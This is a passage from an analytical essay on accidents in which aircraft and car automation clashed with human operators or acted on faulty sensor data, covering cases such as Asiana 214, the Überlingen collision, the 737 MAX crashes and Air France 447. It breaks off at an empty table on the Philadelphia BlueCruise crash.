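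The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* reports that the pilot told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working". The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that he was also worried about landing without automated systems and found the approach very stressful. At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the thrust levers were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too slow and too low. They began a go-around below 100 feet, too late for the aircraft to climb away.

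NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have changed to speed mode and held 137 knots. Holding that speed would have changed the outcome. Asiana's informal practice was to turn both flight directors off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. The crew loosely followed it, but the two switches were never off together. A formal search of the mode logic can expose this dependence on the order of a few actions before anyone flies.

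Other pilots had the same gap in their knowledge. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) reports that a test pilot for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, was surprised in 2010 when a Boeing 787 with a similar autothrottle lost speed in the same way. That flight ended harmlessly. FlightGlobal quotes the head of training at a large 777 operator as saying of the feature, "I don't think it was widely known at all." The NTSB attributed the pilot's error to a "faulty mental model" of the automation, but the other accounts suggest that the design and manuals encouraged that model. The NTSB also listed the systems' complexity and their inadequate description by Boeing and in Asiana's training as contributing factors.

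Observing the pilot would have helped less here than at Nagoya. A pilot who knew he had taken over the thrust and wanted to lose height would also have pulled the levers to idle. This pilot's behaviour differed from an informed pilot's only when the speed fell below 137 knots and he added no power. At 1,200 feet a minute, an aircraft takes 20 seconds to descend from 500 feet to 100.

Speed and height would still have been enough to trigger a useful warning in that time. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls in cruise. The NTSB called for an alert suited to the approach, with a threshold that might account for airspeed, height and the time the engines need to produce thrust. It also wanted a simpler autoflight design and more manual flying at Asiana, and asked the airline to reinforce the callouts pilots make when they change autoflight settings. An alert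 cannot entirely replace those measures, because a crew that understands the mode would add thrust well before the alert sounded.

### The collision over Überlingen

A system can also fail because its designers assumed that people would obey it. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, works independently of air traffic control to warn airline crews of nearby aircraft and give them instructions for avoiding a collision. Each aircraft's computer interrogates the transponders of other aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and recalculates the time until their closest approach every second.

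At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. The resolution advisory instructs the crew to climb or descend, and the computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, sets out the response the software was designed for. The pilot starts to manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerating up or down at about a quarter of *g*, and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If this is not enough, a stronger advisory calls for 2,500 feet a minute and allows 2.5 seconds to react.

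These figures rest on the assumption that the crew always obeys. This is far more optimistic than control theory's assumption of a bounded disturbance.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing courses at about 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, handling the traffic alone while his colleague rested, noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation. The BFU recovered most of the data below from the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

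| Seconds before collision | Event | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Tupolev's descent (feet per minute) | Boeing's descent (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic | 9.9 | About 100 | 0 |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend | 8.5 | About 0 | 0 |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend | 7.1 | 155 | 0 |
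| 28 | Controller has just repeated his instruction | 5.5 | 1,072 | 377 |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster | 4.3 | 1,871 | 1,462 |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster | 1.5 | About 2,000 | About 2,450 |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev crew had heard the advisory. Three seconds after it sounded, a copilot with no duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying then pulled back on the column, and the descent rate stopped increasing. A second later the controller repeated his instruction to descend, the instructor acknowledged it, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also told the crew the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, although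 it was approaching from the left. The navigator expected it to pass beneath them.

This accident was more a dispute over whom to obey than a misreading of a mode. The crew's manual could justify following either the controller or TCAS. One passage described lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, while another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but instructed pilots to follow its advisories. BFU included these partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes. According to FlightGlobal, BFU observed that the system's philosophy allowed pilots only to follow a resolution advisory once it was issued.

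The crews had also trained differently. The Boeing pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev pilots had studied the theory and trained on an aircraft on the ground, and their airline said they had never faced a TCAS event in flight.

The controller did not know that TCAS had intervened. The equipment could have sent its advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link, and he did not hear the Boeing crew report their descent 13 seconds before the collision. He believed that his instruction would separate the aircraft. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, as they had learned to, and descended at the same time as the Tupolev.

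### Checking whether the crew complied

Eight seconds after the first resolution advisory, the Tupolev's computer recorded a descent of 1,072 feet a minute while still instructing the crew to climb, so it had data showing that they were not complying. It also detected that the separation was inadequate, but the software responded by strengthening the original instructions. The Boeing crew, who were already descending as the Tupolev descended too, received an instruction to descend faster.

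Both aircraft carried TCAS version 7, which could reverse an instruction in some circumstances, but not when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. The later version 7.1 compares an aircraft's vertical movement with the instruction its crew has received. If one aircraft is moving the wrong way, the software reverses the instruction to the crew that has been obeying and changes the other crew's instruction to match what they are already doing.

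The recorded data allow a rough estimate of what a reversal could have achieved. Ten seconds after the first resolution advisory, the Tupolev was still about 1,000 feet above the altitude of the collision. If one issued at that moment had only made the Boeing level off, after the usual few seconds for its pilots to respond, the two aircraft would have passed more than 800 feet apart. A climb would have increased the gap.

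The designers of the repaired software replaced an assumption about pilots' behaviour with a measurement of it. The software does not have to determine whether a pilot trusts the controller more than TCAS, has misheard the advisory or is too confused to act, because all three cases produce the same vertical movement and need the same correction.

Timing remains a problem because a crew that is slow to comply can look like one that will not comply. The Tupolev pilot pulled back on the column six seconds after the advisory. If the software had reversed the instructions at that moment and he had kept pulling, both aircraft might have climbed. Waiting longer would have made his intention clearer, but the aircraft were closing by about a nautical mile every five seconds.

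The repair also suits TCAS unusually well. Crews are expected to reach a specific vertical speed by a specific time, so a departure from the expected response is easy to measure, and a second crew can act when the first does not. A lane-centring system has no second driver to instruct if its driver fails to respond.

The accident also led the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, to revise its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The software's original assumption now holds more often, and version 7.1 provides some protection when it doesn't.

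### A turn towards high ground at Cairns

An incident in Australia shows that the pilot's and the automation's intended flight paths can differ even when their intended direction is the same. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) covers an Alliance Airlines flight that left Cairns in darkness on 24 July 2025 with 94 people on board.

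High ground partly surrounds the airport, so the departure procedure required an early left turn onto a track of 030 degrees. The procedure specified the track's direction but not its position, which depended on where the aircraft started turning and how tightly it turned. The flight management system stopped recalculating that position once that leg of the route became active. On this flight, it appears to have fixed the position too early, to the right of the track the aircraft would fly.

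As the first officer turned left by hand, the flight director commanded a right turn towards the computer's track. He followed the command briefly, reducing his bank from 24 degrees to 10, and then resumed the left turn. Once established on 030 degrees, he engaged the autopilot in lateral navigation mode, which follows the computer's track. The crew expected the autopilot to continue on their current path, but it turned right, towards high ground, to reach that track.

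The captain saw the turn and told the first officer to go left. Twelve seconds after engaging the autopilot, with the aircraft heading 058 degrees, the first officer switched to heading mode and selected 030. The crew then focused narrowly on the flight path and did not realise for another three minutes that the landing gear was still down. When the captain noticed, he raised it at once without checking the speed, which reached 17 knots above the retraction limit. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged.

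When the first officer engaged the autopilot, it followed a command that was already on the display. He had just steered against that command, so a system that compared his steering with it could have prompted him to confirm the track before turning. Alliance addressed the problem more directly by bringing forward an avionics upgrade, now installed on all its E190s, that keeps updating the path during the turn. The ATSB expects this to prevent a recurrence. The aircraft would then behave as the crew expected, without any change to their mental model.

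ATSB's *Saab 340's deviation from planned SID flight path* (2026) describes a surprise similar to the right turn at Cairns. After take-off from Townsville, the airliner rolled left, away from its planned departure track, as soon as the first officer engaged the autopilot, and the captain had to resume manual flight. ATSB's lesson from that flight was about finding data errors, so the cause may have been different from the one at Cairns.

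### How far an investigation can be trusted

Flight recorders can show what the automation did and how the pilots used the controls, often to the second, but it is harder to establish what the pilots believed. Überlingen is the best-documented case because the voice recorder captured the crew discussing the conflicting instructions, but the instructor's reply leaves unclear whether he distrusted TCAS or simply thought that the controller had priority. After Asiana, investigators could ask the pilot what he had thought, but he had just survived the crash and knew its cause, which may have influenced his answers. At Cairns, a later recording had overwritten the cockpit audio, so ATSB had to infer from interviews and flight data why the crew forgot the landing gear. It offers the plausible but tentative explanation that the captain's call of "pitch rate" sounded so much like the usual "positive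 rate" that both pilots may have felt they had completed that step.

Knowing the outcome also makes some signals look more obvious than they were. During the departure from Cairns, the crew saw two radio altimeter alerts, correctly decided that they were irrelevant, and carried on. In the same few minutes they overlooked an indication that the gear was down, which became part of the explanation for the incident. Investigators know which indication mattered, but the crew had to sort them while flying a steep climbing turn at night. Similarly, a finding that Asiana's pilots should have abandoned the approach at 500 feet is correct under the airline's procedures, but it does not explain why abandoning it seemed unnecessary to them.

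Choosing causes also involves judgement, and the parties have interests in the result. Asiana blamed the autothrottle's design and the lack of a suitable warning, but conceded that its pilots had failed to monitor their speed and height. The NTSB included the crew's actions in the probable cause and listed the design's complexity as a contributing factor. The two accounts largely agree on the events but differ in emphasis. Even a thorough investigation can leave room for reanalysis. *Final Report*, a later study of Überlingen, found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of the BFU's report, and extended the analysis to the influences on the controller.

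One well-recorded accident is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, and a designer can test a fix against its data. But investigators rarely see the flights on which a pilot pushed against an autopilot for two seconds, realised the mistake and pressed the disconnect button, or those on which a crew rightly overruled the automation without further incident. De Boer and Dekker's survey suggests that harmless surprises far outnumber accidents.

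The Cairns investigation is a rare source of information on such harmless cases. The ATSB searched the aircraft's earlier departures and found two more on which the computer had placed the track too far out. The crews on those flights followed the flight director to the wider track, so they never came into conflict with the automation. The official categories for the 2025 incident are overspeed, incorrect configuration and crew communication. If the pilots had remembered to raise the landing gear, the ATSB might not have investigated the turn towards high ground either.

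## Aircraft accidents in which automation acted on wrong evidence

At Nagoya and San Francisco, the computers had accurate readings, but the crews misunderstood what the automation would do with them. An automatic system can also follow its decision rule correctly and still cause an accident because its estimate of the aircraft's state is wrong. A sensor may give a false reading or none, or the designers' test for a condition such as having landed may fail in circumstances they did not foresee. The crew then has to notice the error and correct it, sometimes within seconds.

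The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Investigators established what the software did on both flights and how Boeing had assumed pilots would respond.

### A trim system with one sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and tests showed that these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing's response included MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that tilts the stabiliser to lower the nose in those conditions. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing needed MCAS to meet the rules on how heavy the controls must feel near a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

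MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, the software moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them.

Boeing originally limited each stabiliser movement to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more at low speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, a movement that takes about nine seconds. From its central position, the stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down.

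Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, but doing so also reset the software. If the angle-of-attack reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim. If each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot then reverses *r* degrees of it, the remaining nose-down error after *n* rounds is *n*(2.5 − *r*). A pilot who reverses the whole movement each time can repeat the cycle indefinitely. If *r* is 2 degrees, each activation starts half a degree further nose-down than the last, and if the stabiliser began in its central position, the fifth activation drives it to its limit. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation, because nothing would have reset the software.

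On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally cuts off nose-down electric trim. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling the aircraft towards a stall, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### Three flights with false readings

A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the faulty sensor in the first accident by 21 degrees. The shop had no written instructions for its test equipment, and one switch in the wrong position would have caused such an error and hidden it. A maintenance engineer installed the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Denpasar on 28 October 2018. The installation test should have revealed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had completed it successfully.

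On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and ran for about 96 minutes. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The crew found a remedy after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations. They used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After the flight, the captain reported the conflicting airspeeds and altitudes but not the stick shaker or the use of the switches.

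The next morning, the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated when the crew retracted the flaps, paused for almost two minutes while they had the flaps out again, and then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming against MCAS. He then handed over control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, and the crew could no longer hold altitude. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

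NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) covers both accidents. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from the captain's angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the other sensor's. The captain reversed part of the first MCAS movement and all of the second, and the crew then apparently used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs that moved the stabiliser, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

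### The pilot in the safety assessment

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond to failures, although MCAS itself did not estimate what its pilots believed. Manufacturers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how reliable the system must be. Boeing classified a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to deal with it. This class allows one failure in 100,000 flight hours, and it meant Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses that might have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

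FAA guidance permitted the assumptions about pilots, and Boeing used them for all its models. These assumptions can be compared with what pilots did, using data from the flight recorders.

| Assumption | Recorded response |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond within three seconds | The Lion Air 610 captain pulled on the column in under two seconds but did not use the trim switches for about ten |
| Pilots promptly trim away the extra force | Corrections varied, and some reversed only part of the movement |
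| The column alone is enough to keep control | It was not enough on Lion Air 610 after repeated, partly corrected activations |
| Pilots recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure | The crew on 28 October took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the Lion Air 610 crew never did, and the Ethiopian crew used the switches but apparently reversed them |

The pilots responded quickly enough with the control column. KNKT points out, however, that they were reacting to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS. They did not know that MCAS was causing the force; Boeing, with the FAA's agreement, had left it out of the pilots' manual.

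Boeing's simulator tests could not reveal this problem. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force and saw the nose drop. They did not simulate the false sensor reading, which in the accidents also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazard after Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, and Boeing kept the same hazard class. But according to KNKT, the simulated movement never reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that crews would trim out each movement.

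The failure also differed from the one in the checklist. A runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, but MCAS stopped, and the pilots could reverse the movement. The noise of the stick shaker may have hidden the sound of the trim wheel. An alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors should have appeared on every MAX, but the software supplier had linked it to an optional indicator that only about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert's checklist required no action from the pilots, so the alert might not have saved either flight, but it could have helped Lion Air's engineers find the faulty sensor.

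Boeing's argument depended heavily on the pilots. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or roughly one per ten million hours. That is a good record for a sensor, but the usual limit for a failure that can destroy the aircraft is one per billion hours. The sensor and pilots together meet that limit only if pilots fail to cope no more than about once in 100 times. Two of the three MAX flights with the fault ended in a crash. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but this outcome is hard to reconcile with pilots failing only once in 100 times. KNKT found that certification analyses left human error out of the probabilities, even where they relied on the crew to contain a failure.

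### What the NTSB recommended and what changed

In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the announcement that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". The agency made seven recommendations to the FAA. It called for manufacturers to identify where they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure, and to examine every alert that failure could trigger, on the MAX and on other US-certified airliners. It also called for the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and standards for systems that help crews find the most urgent action among several alerts. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability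 of human error with a particular design.

The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' performance in that report, and investigators later disagreed about the role the pilots played. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS activation alone as the probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's reply that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the crew recover. AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report* reports a similar complaint by the BEA, France's accident investigation authority, that the Ethiopian report left out its comments on human factors. For Lion Air 610, Indonesian investigators listed the crew's handling among the contributing factors. Aviation Safety Network reproduces their finding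 that weaknesses noted in training had reappeared on the flight.

With better handling, the flight might well have survived, as the one on 28 October did. But after the first accident, regulators had told MAX operators how to respond without requiring formal training. The Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches and apparently used them. If a design is safe only when a crew under that workload performs a procedure correctly, the designers need evidence that ordinary crews can do so.

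The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as a pilot can counteract with the column alone. The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots must train in a simulator. Before the approval, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had airline crews of differing experience try the new procedures in a simulator, so they relied less on the earlier assumption about pilots.

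In December 2020, the US Congress also required manufacturers to disclose to the FAA any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The same law barred approval of new airliners without an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. Congress later exempted the unfinished MAX 7 and MAX 10, but in return required a further source of angle-of-attack data on the MAX and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. In 2024, the FAA revised its main rule on safety assessments, largely to reduce the risk from failures that stay hidden until another failure occurs.

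None of the changes to MCAS requires information about what the pilot believes. Both aircraft already had the data needed to prevent the accidents, because each carried a second sensor whose reading differed from the first by about 20 degrees in one case and 59 in the other.

### When sensors vote

A computer comparing two sensors can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Airbus airliners have three angle-of-attack sensors, so their computers can disregard a reading far from the other two. If each sensor fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least two have failed is about 3*p*². With *p* at one in 100,000, that is three in ten billion. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables two sensors together, the chance of a double failure rises to about one in ten million, more than 300 times higher. The benefit of comparing three sensors therefore depends mainly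 on how independently they fail.

On 27 November 2008, the crew of an XL Airways Germany A320 was flying flight 888T off Perpignan, in southern France, to check the aircraft before its return to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the fuselage without properly protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the cruise, fixing both at nearly the same value. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was still working.

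The crew then tested the low-speed protection at about 3,000 feet, much too low for such a check. They let the speed fall and waited for the software to prevent a stall, but the frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had tilted the stabiliser fully nose-up, and when the pilots added power, the nose rose steeply. They lost control, and all seven people on board died.

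The pilots correctly understood how the protection worked on an aircraft without faults. That understanding led them to wait when they would otherwise have acted, and nothing in the cockpit showed that the protection had been lost. Voting between sensors cannot detect a fault when the sensors agree on a wrong value, but checking their readings over time could have detected this one, because two sensors that stay at one value while the speed and pitch change are probably stuck.

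On Qantas flight 72, a filter failed after the vote among the air-data units had worked. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. One of its three air-data units began to send brief, false spikes, some showing an angle of attack of about 50 degrees. The flight-control computers normally averaged the readings from two of the units. If one of the two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored it and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

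The computers filtered out single spikes, but 1.2 seconds after the first spike they accepted the current reading, and a second spike that arrived at that moment passed through. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back at once, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It fell 690 feet, and a smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, many by hitting the ceiling.

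Australian investigators found that this type of unit had produced such spikes on only three known occasions in more than 128 million hours of operation, and only this flight had pitched down as a result. Testing would have been unlikely to find a fault that rare. An exhaustive search of the filter's logic, like the one Rushby applied to the MD-88 autopilot, could have found the sequence of two spikes if the analysts had included such spikes among the possible inputs. Estimating the pilots' beliefs would not have helped, because the dangerous command ended within about two seconds. Airbus has since redesigned the filter.

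### A landing that the computers did not recognise

Lufthansa flight 2904, an A320 with 70 people on board, had an accident while landing in rain at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, although every sensor worked. The crew expected a crosswind, so they flew slightly faster than normal and put the right wheels down first. By touchdown, the wind had shifted and was partly behind them.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. To prevent the spoilers from opening in flight, the software allowed them to open only if there was enough weight on both main landing gears or the wheels were spinning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. Reverse thrust also required weight on both gears. The left gear touched down about nine seconds after the right, and the wheels were slow to spin up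 on the wet surface. By the time the spoilers and reversers operated, the aircraft had used more than half of the 2,800-metre runway. It ran off the end and hit an embankment, and two people died.

In the Warsaw accident, the pilots' input was better evidence than the sensors. Pilots who select reverse thrust and press the brakes just above a runway almost certainly mean to stop. But the designers had good reason not to rely on the pilots' command alone. In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand after a reverser opened in flight, killing all 223 people on board. A later modification to the A320 kept the test but lowered the weight it required, which makes a repeat of Warsaw less likely, although some landings will fall short of any threshold.

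### When the computers hand over

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation correctly rejects unreliable data. The A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on the night of 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight-control software also switched to a law without angle-of-attack protection, because the measurements needed for that protection were no longer reliable.

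The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. Meanwhile, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The designers had not expected an airliner to be that slow in the air. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the correct action, the speed rose above the threshold and the warning returned, and pulling up again could silence it. The aircraft hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

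The NTSB compared the Air France accident with the MAX crashes because of the failure messages. The BEA had found that the messages, displayed one after another, did not help the crew identify blocked probes or choose the right procedure. It recommended that Europe's regulator study a dedicated warning for such events. The NTSB notes that the case was closed in 2019 with the response graded only "partially adequate".

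Bainbridge's argument applies almost exactly, because the task passed to pilots who had rarely flown by hand at high altitude and had only seconds to find out what had changed. They could tell from the disconnection that they had control, but not which instruments they could trust.

### The A320 recall of 2025

Data can also become corrupted inside a computer. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on when its nose dropped without a command. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop lasted four to five seconds, and the autopilot then corrected the path. This probably happened as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands into movements of the control surfaces. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to *single event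 upset*, a page from the space-weather centre SIDC.

The crew diverted to Tampa. The number of injuries is uncertain because AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes 22 injuries* also quotes an early NTSB count of ten.

Airbus's preliminary explanation was that intense solar radiation might have caused the computer to malfunction. A high-energy particle can change a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and software normally has to detect and discard the bad value. NTSB (2025) lists the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November, European and US regulators ordered airlines to modify affected aircraft before flying them again, in most cases by restoring an earlier version of the software. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that the US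 order covered about 545.

EASA (2026), the European regulator, has since replaced its emergency order with one that offers other ways to comply. It attributes the susceptibility to a software update. The role of radiation on this flight is less certain, because a changed bit may leave no trace. The recall shows that the reliability of a computer's evidence can change while an aircraft is in service, even if the sensors stay the same.

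### What each remedy leaves open

More sensors help only against faults they do not share, so designers can add a different kind of measurement. In steady, wings-level flight, the angle of attack is roughly the aircraft's pitch minus its climb angle through the air. Gyroscopes and air data give both, so a computer can check an angle-of-attack vane without a second vane. Such a check would have rejected the Ethiopian reading of 74.5 degrees at once, because an airliner climbing normally with its nose up 15 degrees cannot have an angle of attack that high.

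But different measurements may still share a hidden input. On the MAX, the computers used the angle of attack to correct the airspeed and altitude readings, so one bad vane made three instruments disagree. A system that treated these disagreements as independent evidence would have overestimated the strength of that evidence.

Limiting the automation's authority works whatever the cause of the error. It reverses the requirement from control theory, so that the pilot can recover from the worst command the automation can give. The limit may, however, leave the system too weak for its job, which is why Boeing raised MCAS's limit. The limit also has to cover the total effect of repeated commands. Even at the original limit of 0.6 degrees, seven uncorrected movements would have driven the stabiliser to its stop.

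Switching off an automated system is a good response when the aircraft flies well without it. The revised MCAS can switch off because a pilot can safely fly a MAX without it, although the controls feel lighter near a stall. Losing stall protection in an A330 at night in cloud leaves the crew with a harder task. In a gentler handover, the automation might hold a safe pitch and power setting while the display shows which data has failed, giving the pilots time to work out what is happening. This requires at least one data source that the computer can still rely on, and the crew must understand that the automation is only holding the aircraft steady and has not solved the problem.

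A computer with only the pilot's input and a stall warning could not have distinguished the Lion Air flight, where the warning was false, from the Air France flight, where it was true. Pilots on both flights pulled back while the warning sounded. Treating the pilot's resistance as evidence of a false reading would have helped on the MAX, where crews pulled and trimmed against MCAS for minutes, but it would have been wrong on the Air France flight.

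## Crash investigations of automated cars

An airliner's flight-data recorder covers the whole flight, so investigators can usually compare the pilots' inputs with the automation's commands at every moment. Cars keep far less data. The NTSB investigated two fatal 2024 crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode. The module that stores what the sensors detect ahead held two seconds of data from before one crash and none from the other. Investigators could still use other recorders and the physical evidence to work out much of why neither car braked for a stationary vehicle in its lane.

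### The Honda in San Antonio

The driver in San Antonio had about 12 seconds to see the stationary Honda. The road was straight for 1,300 feet before the Honda, street lights lit all the lanes, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of him changed lanes quickly and got past it. She estimated that she was 5 to 15 seconds ahead of him, too far for her car to have hidden the Honda from him.

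The driver was following directions to a charging station, shown on the centre screen. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. NTSB's breakdown of the last five seconds lists three looks at the road, of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, which total one second, but another passage of the report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds.

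Glances that short may not be enough when a driver expects an empty road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Traffic on the motorway was sparse that night, so the driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

With the braking of 7 m/s² and the 0.3-second delay assumed earlier, the vehicle needed about 90 metres to stop from 74.7 mph, and the Honda was in view from almost 400 metres away. An emergency braking system that recognised the Honda at any time in the first nine seconds after it came into view could have prevented the crash.

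Another recorder shows that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. It does not show whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software filtered it out, because the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power explained the missing data, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB also could not establish why the Honda had stopped. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas legal limit.

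### Two seconds of data from Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a broken-down Toyota Prius stood in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around both cars and hit the barriers beyond them. The Ford, travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, then struck the Elantra. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

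The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. An interior camera image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The object was in line with her view of the road, so Ford's gaze monitor would have counted looking at it as looking ahead.

The Ford combined radar and camera data to identify the vehicle in front. For comparison with the Ford's record, the last column gives the Elantra's actual distance, estimated from the car's speed.

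| Time before impact | What the software recorded ahead | Distance to the Elantra |
|---|---|---|
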